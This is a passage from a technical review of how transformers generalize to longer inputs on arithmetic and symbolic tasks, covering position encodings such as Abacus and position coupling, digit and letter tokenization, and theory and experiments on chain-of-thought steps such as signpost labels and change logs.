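During training, the Abacus numbering starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so sums of up to 20 digits train the vectors for positions up to about 120. A 16-layer transformer trained on such sums got 92.9% of longer ones exactly right, averaged over lengths up to 100 digits. Repeating a block of layers and feeding the input back in at each layer raised this to 99.1%. Accuracy remained high up to about 120 digits, six times the training length, whereas the best earlier method had reached two and a half times.

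Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same idea in *Position Coupling*. They pad the shorter number with zeros, reverse only the answer, and give digits in the same column the same position. In 384 + 057 = 1440, the 8, the 5 and the first 4 of the answer share a position. Single-layer models trained on sums of up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% at lengths up to 200 digits, the longest tested in that experiment. With 10-digit training, median accuracy stayed above 95% only up to 70 digits, and with 20-digit training up to 135. These results are somewhat optimistic because Cho and colleagues used the loss on 200-digit sums to choose which version of each model to evaluate. A developer with only short sums might have chosen a worse version.

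Their comparisons help to separate the effect of alignment from that of familiarity with the positions. Ordinary absolute positions with a random starting point also expose the model to every position during training, but models trained this way did not extrapolate well, and neither did NoPE models. Index hints, the letter markers that Zhou and colleagues used, worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely at 70 and above.

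One-layer NoPE models fail because of limited expressivity. Such a model cannot distinguish "384 + 57 =" from "483 + 57 =", because both contain the same tokens and end in the same token. It must therefore begin both answers with the same units digit, although the correct digits are 1 and 0. Its accuracy can be at most 6.2% on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums.

### Who supplied the algorithm?

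Researchers disagree about what such success shows. On one view, the network could learn the algorithm all along, and the right encoding reveals it. McLeish and colleagues argue that keeping track of each digit's place is harder for transformers than addition itself. The attention patterns that Cho and colleagues found in a trained one-layer model support this view. One attention head read the two digits in the current column, and the other read the previous column, including its answer digit, to determine the carry. The answer digit matters when that column's two digits add up to 9, because a 0 in the answer then means that a carry came in and must be passed on. The model learned this without being given the rule. The pattern closely matched a solution that Cho and colleagues had constructed by hand, which can add numbers of more than eight million digits if its vectors have 64 entries.

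On the other view, the designer has supplied part of the algorithm. Lining up the columns is the first step of addition as schools teach it, and the encoding performs that step before the network starts. Cho and colleagues describe their method as injecting a task's known structure, and they limit it to tasks where that structure is explicit.

Sorting provides some evidence for this second view, since Abacus helped when the problem was to line up digits but hurt when it was to handle more items. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to ten numbers of up to ten digits each. With numbers of up to 30 digits, models using Abacus sorted 68.6% of lists correctly, compared with 55.3% for those using FIRE, a learned relative encoding. With lists of up to 30 numbers instead, accuracy was only 9.7% with Abacus and 21.4% with FIRE.

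The two views are compatible, but they matter for different forecasts. The addition results show that transformers can learn to carry digits in numbers longer than those they were trained on. But these results are weak evidence about a new task where nobody has labelled which parts belong together, because finding those parts may be most of the difficulty.

### A transformer with 280 parameters

The most extreme example of a fitted encoding is in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, August 2026). The paper presents a transformer with only 280 learnable parameters that evaluates logical formulas such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)).

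The network's positional encoding tracks bracket depth with two counts. One adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, and the other does the matching count backwards from the end. In ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), the count is highest inside (1 or 0) and (not 0). The network evaluates both at once and replaces each with its value, 1. A second pass through the same layer evaluates (1 and 1), and the network stops because no brackets are left. The number of passes equals the depth of nesting, so the limits on networks of fixed depth do not apply.

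Ito and colleagues trained the network from random weights on formulas nested one or two deep. It then got all 100 test formulas right at each depth from 3 to 30, including formulas as long as 7,441 tokens. Slightly larger versions did equally well on arithmetic modulo 10 and on nested list operations such as taking a maximum. Across the three tasks, 28 of 30 training runs found an exact solution. Standard transformers that reuse their layers in the same way did not generalize, whether they used learned encodings, RoPE or FIRE. On logical formulas they were nearly perfect at depth 2 but got between 50% and 61% right at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%.

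This comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding, because the small network also confines attention to one innermost bracket at a time, uses no softmax, and restricts many of its weights to values such as −1, 0 and 1. The running count and the rule of starting with the deepest brackets are built in, while the network has to learn that an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, which tokens to combine, and what each operation does. This design gives even more help than Abacus does, and the help is specific to fully bracketed expressions. Ito and colleagues state that their design does not directly support long addition with carries.

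### What carries over to language models

General language models need an encoding that works for all kinds of text, and most leading open models in 2024 used RoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models with about a billion parameters on computer code, using a training length of 1,024 tokens. Beyond that length, the RoPE model's predictions broke down, while the NoPE and ALiBi models kept working up to almost twice that length. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports a similar pattern for models with 1.1 billion parameters. NoPE matched RoPE within the training length of 2,048 tokens, and beyond it NoPE reduced the errors without eliminating them.

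Good predictions on long text are only weak evidence that a model can use distant information. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite a study that reproduced ALiBi's success by hiding all tokens beyond a certain distance. Hiding distant tokens may do little harm when predicting ordinary text, but it would make addition fail if the digits were too far apart.

In a preliminary experiment, Kazemnejad and colleagues fine-tuned their billion-parameter models on the original tasks, and the choice of encoding no longer made any difference. They attribute this to the problems being far shorter than the stretches of text the models had trained on. A problem of 100 symbols has no unfamiliar positions for a language model trained on thousands of tokens at a time. The failures that randomized positions fix in small models are therefore poor evidence for forecasting how large models will do on short problems.

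Randomized positions have the best evidence of helping beyond synthetic tasks. Ruoss and colleagues tested them only on synthetic tasks, but *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) extends the idea to fractional positions. It reports better length generalization and better results on commonsense reasoning tests for which the models had no specific training.

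Abacus embeddings are compatible with general models because they apply only to digits and leave the encoding of other text unchanged. Combining them with RoPE or FIRE improved addition, but McLeish and colleagues did not test the combination on natural language. Cho and colleagues leave open how to find suitable couplings for ordinary text, where no one can specify in advance which words belong together. Both methods also require each digit to be a separate token, and not every language model tokenizes numbers this way.

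## How much does the splitting of text and numbers into tokens matter?

How a model splits its input into tokens can determine whether it gets the right answer when adding two long numbers or counting letters, at least when it has to answer immediately. Large reasoning models overcome much of this difficulty by first writing the symbols out one at a time, which often takes tens of times as many tokens.

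### Symbols and subwords

Formal language experiments usually give each symbol its own token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, treats every character as one token and leaves real tokenization aside. Most language models instead use subword tokenization, which splits text into common chunks. The standard method, byte pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The model behind ChatGPT splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München", according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The model has to infer from its training which letters a token contains.

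If a tokenizer grouped binary digits in threes, 1101 would become 110 and 1. To compute parity, a model would have to learn which of the 14 possible tokens contain an odd number of 1s, and then whether the number of such tokens is even. A wrong answer could come from either step. With one token per symbol, the model would only have to learn the parity rule.

### Grouping digits from the left or the right

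Byte pair encoding splits numbers into tokens haphazardly. Singh and Strouse point out in *Tokenization counts* (2024) that 710 might get its own token while 711 does not. Many developers have therefore adopted fixed rules. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

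OpenAI's tokenizers group digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, gives 1, 234 and 567. The difference matters when a sum has more digits than the numbers being added.

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 456 7 | 895 167 8 | 101 862 45 |
| From the right | 1 234 567 | 8 951 678 | 10 186 245 |

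When 1,234,567 and 8,951,678 are grouped from the right, their tokens add like columns of digits. 567 + 678 gives 245 and a carry, 234 + 951 plus the carry gives 186 and another carry, and 1 + 8 plus that carry gives 10. Grouping from the left puts the token boundaries of the sum in different places from those of the two numbers, because the sum has an extra digit. The 8 in the sum's second token, 862, comes from the last digits of 123 and 895, while the 6 and the 2 come from the first two digits of 456 and 167, plus a carry from the last digits of those tokens. If the sum had seven digits, the boundaries would line up here too.

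Singh and Strouse tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, using commas to make the tokenizer group digits from the right instead of the left. With eight worked examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hashes worked about as well as commas, so familiarity with commas does not explain the gain. Adding separators between groups counted from the left did not help, so the extra tokens do not explain it either.

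GPT-3.5's errors are consistent with the shifted token borders. When digits were grouped from the left, it got only 8.25% of sums right if the answer was longer than both addends, but about 94% if the answer was as long as one of them. In two thirds of those easier problems, the addends had different lengths, so their tokens did not line up. Accuracy apparently depended on whether the answer lined up with the longer addend. In nearly every failure on the harder problems, the first three digits of the answer were right and the fourth, which begins the second token, was wrong. Accuracy showed no clear relation to the number of carries.

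Later models still showed traces of the grouping. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two random numbers of equal length, up to 100 digits, and write only the answer. GPT-5, which also groups digits from the left, was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. About 60% of such sums have one more digit than the numbers being added, whatever their length, so the extra digit cannot explain this pattern.

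Many of the errors Bie and colleagues found were misalignments, in which the answer began as if one number had been shifted sideways. The most common shift was three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in threes, and one digit in the Gemini 2.5 models, which appear to read digits singly. But the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so smaller tokens do not eliminate these errors.

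### Writing the lowest digit first

Even with one token per digit, the usual order of digits makes addition harder to learn for a model that writes from left to right. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. When it wrote answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 training examples. When it wrote them in reverse, so that 128 + 367 gave 594 instead of 495, accuracy jumped to nearly 100% at around 2,500 examples.

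The first digit of a sum can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 555 + 444 is 999, but 555 + 445 is 1000. A model that starts with the highest digit therefore has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. If it starts with the lowest digit, each step needs only two input digits and a carry of 0 or 1, however long the numbers are.

This makes a simple rule available, but models may not learn a version of it that works at every length. Lee and colleagues' models struggled with number lengths missing from the training data, even when the data included both shorter and longer numbers. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained to add four numbers did not master the digits in the order a person would, even with reversed answers. Lee and colleagues also found that fine-tuning pretrained models on reversed answers could lower accuracy, because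 the format was unfamiliar to models that had learned from ordinary text.

Output tokens that hold several digits take away some of the benefit of working digit by digit, because the model has to produce all the digits of a token in a single forward pass. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on three-digit sums and varied the tokenization of the problem and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, but models that wrote it as one token did not, whether they read the problem as digits or as whole numbers. At the equals sign, the internal states of the digit-by-digit models revealed only the first digit they had to write, while those of the other models revealed all three.

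Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output tokens determine the difficulty and the input tokens hardly matter. Their best training runs support this less clearly. The model scored 98.9% when it read separate digits and answered in whole-number tokens, and 98.6% when it did the reverse. It did clearly worse, at 85.3%, only when both input and output used whole-number tokens. Each number in this experiment also fitted into one token, so no token boundary had to fall inside a number. Input tokens do seem to matter for longer numbers. When GPT-3.5 read digits grouped from the left, answering in groups formed from the right helped much less than first rewriting the problem in those groups.

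### Counting letters

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) asked GPT-4o mini to count the *a*s in random strings of *a*s and *b*s. They wrote each string in four ways, which changed how the tokenizer split it. The model either answered immediately or kept a running count in writing. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Format | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, running count |
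|---|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| a b b a | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| a, b, b, a | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

In the first format, where the letters are unseparated, a token usually covers two to four letters. In the middle two, each letter often shares a token with a space or comma, and in the last, each letter is its own token. On long strings, putting letters in separate tokens helped a lot when the model kept a running count, but hardly at all when it answered without one. Keeping a running count did not help on long unseparated strings, and all the errors Zhang and colleagues examined there were undercounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with commas, which raised its accuracy on long strings from 50.6% to 91.4%.

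The choice of letter also affected accuracy, even though renaming the symbols in a formal language does not change the problem. On long strings with quotation marks and a running count, GPT-4o mini got 56.1% right when counting *a*s and 70.8% when counting *b*s.

The added punctuation also makes the strings longer and less natural, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tokens. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) instead left the text unchanged and measured how accuracy correlated with properties of the strings and their tokens, using seven models and strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text. Accuracy in counting a letter had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the string (−0.05 on average). It correlated more strongly with the string's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). But when models had to find a letter's first position, accuracy tended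 to be lower if the token containing that letter was longer (−0.23). Models have probably learned the spelling of many ordinary words from their training text, but that would not help with a random string of *a*s and *b*s.

Exact letter counting is still possible when text is split into tokens. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", a model could store the number of *r*s in each token and add 1 + 0 + 2. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) makes this argument for any finite vocabulary. Some models seem to do part of this. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on words containing a given letter one, two or three times. The models did little better than guessing in a single forward pass, but simple classifiers could read the letter counts from their internal states. Some of the last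 layers lowered the probability of the correct answer.

More tokens per item do not always make counting harder. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that models counted items in lists of random strings more accurately than in other lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although each string took about four times as many tokens.

### Models that read every letter

A model that reads bytes, which correspond roughly to single letters, avoids subwords. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares five pairs of byte and subword models on inserting, deleting, swapping and replacing letters in words. The byte models got at least 99.2% right on every task, while the subword models got between 3.2% and 41.1%.

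Reading bytes is not enough by itself for a model to manipulate letters reliably. In *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025), a byte model swapped letters correctly in 1.9% of benchmark cases, against 1.6% for a subword model that could spell 91.5% of words. In *Bolmo* (2025), a subword model's score on the same benchmark rose from 56.9 to 78.6 after it was converted to read bytes. But most of that gain came from further training on data that included letter exercises, which alone raised the original subword model's score to 72.9.

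Most language models still use subwords, although LMU Munich reported in October 2026 that researchers can convert existing models to use bytes with less than one percent of the usual training. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps the subwords and adds each token's spelling to its vector, which improved results even on benchmarks that have little to do with spelling.

### What remains when models can spell things out

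Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 could make up for the wrong grouping by copying the problem out with commas before solving it. Its accuracy was then almost as high as when the original problem included commas.

Reasoning models do something similar without being shown how. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on practical tasks that depend on single characters. One task was to list every difference between two grids of symbols. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.07 out of 1 and used 1,331 tokens per problem. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that split tokens into characters as it worked, scored 0.97 and used 12,665. These two models differ in their training, so a comparison within one model is more informative. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 0.95 at high.

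Some difficulties remained even with long reasoning. GPT-5 got only 40% of cipher problems exactly right, though its answers averaged 96% similarity to the correct ones. Small models gained much less from reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model did worse than its non-reasoning counterpart on most tasks, and on one of them its accuracy fell when Hou and colleagues made it reason for more than about 2,000 tokens.

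### Moving results from one setting to another

When a deployed model fails a symbol task, the cause may be how the input was split into tokens rather than the rule the model had to apply. In Sato's parity test, GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer for 11000. If it groups digits as GPT-5 does, it received this string as two tokens, 110 and 00. But it would also have received every four-digit string as two tokens, and it got all of those right, so the grouping is at most part of the explanation.

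A forecaster can check whether tokenization caused a failure by repeating the test with separators between the symbols, or with letters in place of digits. If accuracy rises sharply, the model can apply the rule and tokenization was interfering. If it does not, the failure may have another cause. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), replacing spaces with commas corrected the count of repeated words in some models and made no difference in others. Digit grouping cannot explain the Qwen models' multiplication errors, because those models read one digit at a time.

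Differences in tokenization can also confound comparisons between models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 69% of them, researchers did not mention that the models they compared tokenize numbers differently. A model's rank in such a paper may partly reflect its tokenizer.

Successes in small experiments can also fail to carry over to models that split text and numbers differently. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, for example, a token's place value depends on the length of the whole number, which makes it harder for a positional encoding to line up the digits. A model with subword tokens also has to learn which characters each token contains, even for rare tokens.

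We can more safely assume that the failure on parity carries over, at least for a single forward pass. Suppose again that the tokenizer groups bits in threes. The parity of a string made only of the tokens 100 and 000 depends on whether the number of 100 tokens is even, which is the original problem with longer names for the symbols, so C-RASP still has no program for it. C-RASP still has a program for majority, which counts each kind of token and weights it by its surplus of 1s over 0s, but a network would have to learn the right weight for each token.

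## What do written intermediate steps add?

Written intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, let a transformer spread a computation over many forward passes instead of fitting it into a single pass of fixed depth. With enough steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any algorithm. But a model trained on short problems may still fail on problems that need more steps than it wrote in training, and its success depends heavily on the format of the steps.

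### Early results with scratchpads

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write out a calculation in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the model copied the problem, added 9 and 7 to get 6 with a carry of 1, added 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and then wrote 86. They fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on adding numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while larger models trained with one did better than smaller ones.

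Scratchpads also helped at familiar lengths. The table gives percent accuracy for evaluating polynomials and predicting the output of short artificial Python programs.

| Task | Method | Answer only | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Examples in the prompt | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Python programs | Examples in the prompt | 11 | 26.5 |
| Python programs | Fine-tuning | 20 | 41.5 |

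The 26.5 figure depends on lenient scoring, because the model repeatedly gave the final result the wrong variable name. On programs written by people, the scratchpad at first lowered accuracy. After training on 374 programs, a model that traced each line solved 5.1% of the test programs, compared with 10.3% for a model that answered directly. With about 17,000 more training programs, the tracing model rose to 17.3% and the direct one fell to 5.1%. Models apparently need a lot of training on a new format before it helps.

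Two extra digits is a mild test of length generalization, and Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran a harder one in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LaMDA, a family of Google language models, to write the running parity after each bit. The training strings had up to about 20 bits and the test strings up to 40. The models were nearly perfect at the training lengths but got much worse on longer strings, as did models that answered without steps.

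On the longer strings, the models got even the first few steps wrong, although they could do the same steps on short strings. Anil and colleagues tried padding the strings with dummy symbols, so that every input had the same number of tokens and each bit was at a familiar distance from the step that used it. This helped, but large errors remained. They concluded that the main problem was distraction, meaning that the models could no longer find the bit they needed when the input contained more bits.

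A LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters did much better without any fine-tuning. Its prompt presented parity as a series of coin flips and included a few short worked examples. The model stayed fairly accurate on problems with up to 20 flips. Each flip had a number and a person's name, as in "(3) After Ward flips, coin becomes heads", which probably helped the model match each step to its line in the problem. But the labels were not enough on their own. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on coin-flip problems without worked examples in the prompt, it did worse on the longest problems than it had before fine-tuning.

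### Why feeding output back adds computation

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can compute in one pass. When the model writes a token and reads it back, a result from the last layer becomes an input to the first layer of the next pass. Writing a token also removes small errors, as Nye and colleagues point out. The internal vector that represents "odd" may be slightly off, but the written token is always the same symbol.

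Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. It writes the output of one gate per step. Suppose a circuit computes NOT x and then combines the result with y using AND. If x is 0 and y is 1, the model writes 1 for the first gate, reads it back, and writes 1 for the second. Each step only has to look up at most two earlier values and apply one gate, so a deeper circuit does not require a deeper transformer.

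A few intermediate steps add very little. If a model writes ten binary tokens after reading 1,000 symbols, it can produce only 1,024 sequences. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a transformer with fixed precision still cannot compute parity on long inputs when the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

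They also tested whether the steps help by adding computation or only by giving the model more information during training. For S5, the five-object shuffling task, they trained some models to write the intermediate arrangements and read them back. Other models had to predict the same arrangements but could not read their predictions. The second group mostly scored about 20%, which is chance level, while the first group solved the task with only a few layers. This is good evidence that the gain comes from reading the steps back. However, each model was trained and tested at the same sequence length, so the experiment does not measure extrapolation.

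Written steps also have to contain intermediate results to be useful. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A model that can simulate a Turing machine can run any algorithm. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) gave the first proof that transformers can do this. The proof's network produces one output for each step of the machine, recording the machine's state and the symbol under its head.

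1. A feed-forward network applies the machine's rule, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. Attention combines all the moves so far to work out which cell of the tape the head has reached.
3. Attention finds the last step at which the head was on that cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The construction needs hard attention and numbers of unlimited precision. Pérez and colleagues show that the result fails at fixed precision. Many later proofs reuse their techniques, according to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

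Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, adapted the proof to decoder-only models. Their main difficulty was that attention produces averages, so the same cell number looks different at different points in the text. Cell 3 might appear as 3/10 after ten tokens and as 3/50 after fifty. They solved this by pairing the first fraction with 1/10 and the second with 1/50. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/50, 1/50) point in the same direction, so layer normalization can rescale them to be identical. They then worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes.

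| Written steps for an input of n symbols | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that a machine can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, including S5, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

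The positive results in the last two rows assume slightly modified normalization and idealized attention, and the last row also assumes that a position cannot attend to itself. Merrill and Sabharwal note that taking as many steps as the last row describes would probably require too much computation to be practical for a large model.

Chains of thought therefore remove the expressivity limit on S5, but these proofs do not show that training will find the right weights. Li and colleagues' construction uses different weights for each input length, so it gives no reason to expect length generalization. The third step of the 2019 construction, finding the most recent value in a cell, is a flip-flop task, and trained transformers occasionally make errors on these.

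### Which steps will a model learn to continue?

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of C-RASP, the small counting language, to written steps. A C-RASP program repeatedly chooses the next token, adds it to the text and runs again. If such a program exists for a task, the idealized learner of Huang and colleagues will eventually find a transformer that writes the steps correctly at much greater lengths.

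No C-RASP program can compute parity in one pass, but one can do it by writing intermediate steps. The program writes E for "even", then alternates between O and E until it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, which has three 1s, it writes E O E O, and the last letter is the answer. At each step, the program only has to compare two counts and look at the previous letter.

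The more obvious format, O E E O for 1101, gives the running parity after every bit, so the model has to find the next bit before it can write each letter. In a long string of 0s and 1s, only position distinguishes that bit from the others, and the LaMDA models had trouble finding bits by position.

The main negative result of Kraus and colleagues, published in April 2026, concerns models with standard positional encodings and a finite alphabet. They proved that any language a C-RASP program can decide by writing steps is in TC0, however many steps the program writes. The steps depend on the input only through a fixed number of counts and the last few symbols. For an input of 1,000 symbols, three counts have at most about a billion combinations of values, and in general the number of combinations is bounded by a power of the input length. A circuit can therefore compute the counts and look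 up the final answer in a table without reproducing the steps.

A transformer that writes one arrangement per move can express a solution to S5 for any number of moves. But if S5 is outside TC0, as most theorists believe, no format with a finite alphabet guarantees length generalization for the idealized learner. The theorem does not rule out generalization to twice the training length, because it only proves that the learner will fail at some test lengths, which may be far greater than the training length.

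### Labels and change logs

The difficulty comes from copying text that contains repeats and from finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Copying is hard because a model that rewrites the whole tape after every step has to keep track of which of many identical symbols it has reached.

Kraus and colleagues solve the copying problem with signpost tokens, unique labels for the cells of the tape. A model can find a cell by looking for its label and move to the next cell by writing the next label. Signposts generalize the letter markers, or index hints, that Zhou and colleagues used for addition.

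The model solves the second problem by logging changes instead of values. Suppose a machine counts up in binary on a two-cell tape, with the ones digit in cell p and the twos digit in cell q.

| Number | p | q | Changes written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p: 0→1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | p: 1→0, q: 0→1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | p: 0→1 |

To count to 4, the machine needs the current value of p. The log contains two changes of p from 0 to 1 and one change back. The model computes a total for each value, starting at 1 for the initial value, 0, and at 0 for the other value, 1. It adds one for each change to that value and subtracts one for each change away from it. The total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the value 0 and 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 for the value 1, so p contains 1.

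A program that can only count can determine the current value of p from the logged changes, because their order does not matter. If the model had logged only the new values of p, the record would be 1, 0, 1. The record 1, 1, 0 has the same counts but ends with a different value, so the model could not determine p's current value by counting.

In the full construction, the model writes four tokens for each step of the machine: the machine's state, the label of the current cell, a separator, and either the change or a note that nothing changed. Kraus and colleagues proved that with these two devices, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine and generalize to longer runs. The text grows only in proportion to the input length plus the number of steps the machine takes. The construction requires an unlimited supply of labels, because a longer tape needs more of them.

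### Experiments with the new formats

To test these ideas, Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters from scratch on three tasks. The training problems were up to 30 long and the test problems up to 60. Length meant the number of bits for parity, the number of truth values and operators for Boolean formulas, and the number of swaps for S5. Each example started its position numbering at a random point, so the models saw all the position values and labels during training.

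| Task | Ordinary steps | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Failed on longer strings | Generalized to twice the training length with a change log |
| Boolean formulas | Generalized poorly | Generalized much better with signposts |
| S5 | Generalized poorly | Reached about 1.7 times the training length with signposts, and did notably better with a change log as well |

These results show what a good run can achieve, because Kraus and colleagues reported the best three runs for each format. They chose those runs using validation problems that were also up to twice the training length. S5 was difficult even with the new format. The models needed extra weight on the most important tokens during training, and when the training length rose to 50, only one run generalized. Kraus and colleagues suspect they didn't train these models long enough.

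In a simpler version of the S5 task, with only two kinds of object in the five places, signposts greatly reduced copying errors, such as picking the wrong places to swap. On long problems, the errors made by models with signposts alone were mostly incorrect updates to the arrangement. The change log kept those errors rare too.

For Boolean formulas, the signposts also gave the model the order of evaluation. In the formula (false OR NOT (false AND true)), the experimenters numbered the parts in the order the model should evaluate them and marked each operator with the numbers of the parts it combines. AND was number 3 and was marked as combining parts 1 and 2. The model could follow the numbers without working out how the brackets were nested. As with Abacus embeddings, the designer had supplied part of the algorithm, so the gain is weak evidence about unannotated formulas.

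The same labels also helped existing language models. The experimenters gave Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 70B five worked examples each, then tested them on problems of length 10 to 30. The labels generally improved results on Boolean formulas and S5, especially on longer problems. Without the labels, the models sometimes did worse than guessing because they stopped following the required format.

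In another test, the models read a list of variable assignments and had to give the final values without writing any steps. All three did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, such as "node_a: 9 -> 0". But writing those comments requires running the program, so the test shows that a change log is easy for the models to read and gives little evidence of whether a model would keep an accurate one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the tests included no reasoning models, which choose their own format for intermediate steps.

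Other formats have improved length generalization on parity. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, each step contained a pointer to a bit, the value of that bit and the parity so far. Models trained on up to 30 bits generalized to longer strings in tests of up to 60. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) trained models with a scratchpad on strings of 10 to 40 bits and tested them on up to 200. Length generalization became significantly worse when the experimenters replaced a position scheme related to the position coupling of Cho and colleagues. In both papers, the successful version made it easier to find the right bit.

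### What the theorems leave open

The positive theorem, like the earlier guarantee for C-RASP, is about an idealized learner. Kraus and colleagues say it remains an open question how gradient descent could reliably achieve this kind of generalization. They cite a 2025 proof by Yu Huang, Zixin Wen and others that gradient descent can learn to track permutations at greater lengths with a chain of thought, but the proof also requires a growing supply of labels.

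A real model has a finite vocabulary, but it needs only finitely many labels because its context window is also finite. If the window holds N tokens and every second token is a label, N/2 labels are enough. A language model could also write labels as ordinary numbers. The negative theorem would still apply, since it covers every format with a finite alphabet, but a label of four three-digit tokens can distinguish a trillion cells, far more than any current context window could hold.

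A more practical difficulty is choosing what to log. Every change in a Turing machine happens in a definite cell, but it may be hard to say in advance what would count as a cell in a legal argument or a software project.

In 2025 Kaiying Hou, Eran Malach and colleagues proposed Turing Programs, in which a model copies the tape at each step with small changes. The method supports length generalization, but according to Kraus and colleagues it does not allow repeated sequences of symbols in the input or the steps. This restriction makes copying easier but rules out full Turing completeness, since many computations need to store repetitive data.

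In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) have transformers simulate a counter machine instead of a machine with a tape. A counter machine stores everything in a few numbers that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Counter machines are as powerful as Turing machines, and they suit a network that is good at counting. C-RASP programs that write intermediate steps can recognize any language over a single letter that a Turing machine can recognize, such as the set of strings whose length is prime.

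This result is compatible with the TC0 limit because there is only one string of each length over a single letter, so the circuit for that length can have the answer built in. With more letters, order matters, and Jiang and colleagues show that such programs cannot even recognize palindromes. They restore full Turing completeness, with a guarantee of length generalization, by adding a special relative positional encoding.

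That encoding turns the input into a number, which can make the computation very slow. A string of 20 bits, read as a binary number, can exceed a million, and a counter machine may have to count through that value. Kraus and colleagues point out that their own construction uses standard encodings and ties the number of written steps to the Turing machine's running time. They also note that nobody has yet trained a language model with the special encoding.

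### Training the steps away

Written steps take time and computing power, so researchers have tried using them in training and then removing them. Nye and colleagues took a model that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained it further to give the answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never used a scratchpad, so practice with the steps apparently had not taught it to do the same work in a single pass.

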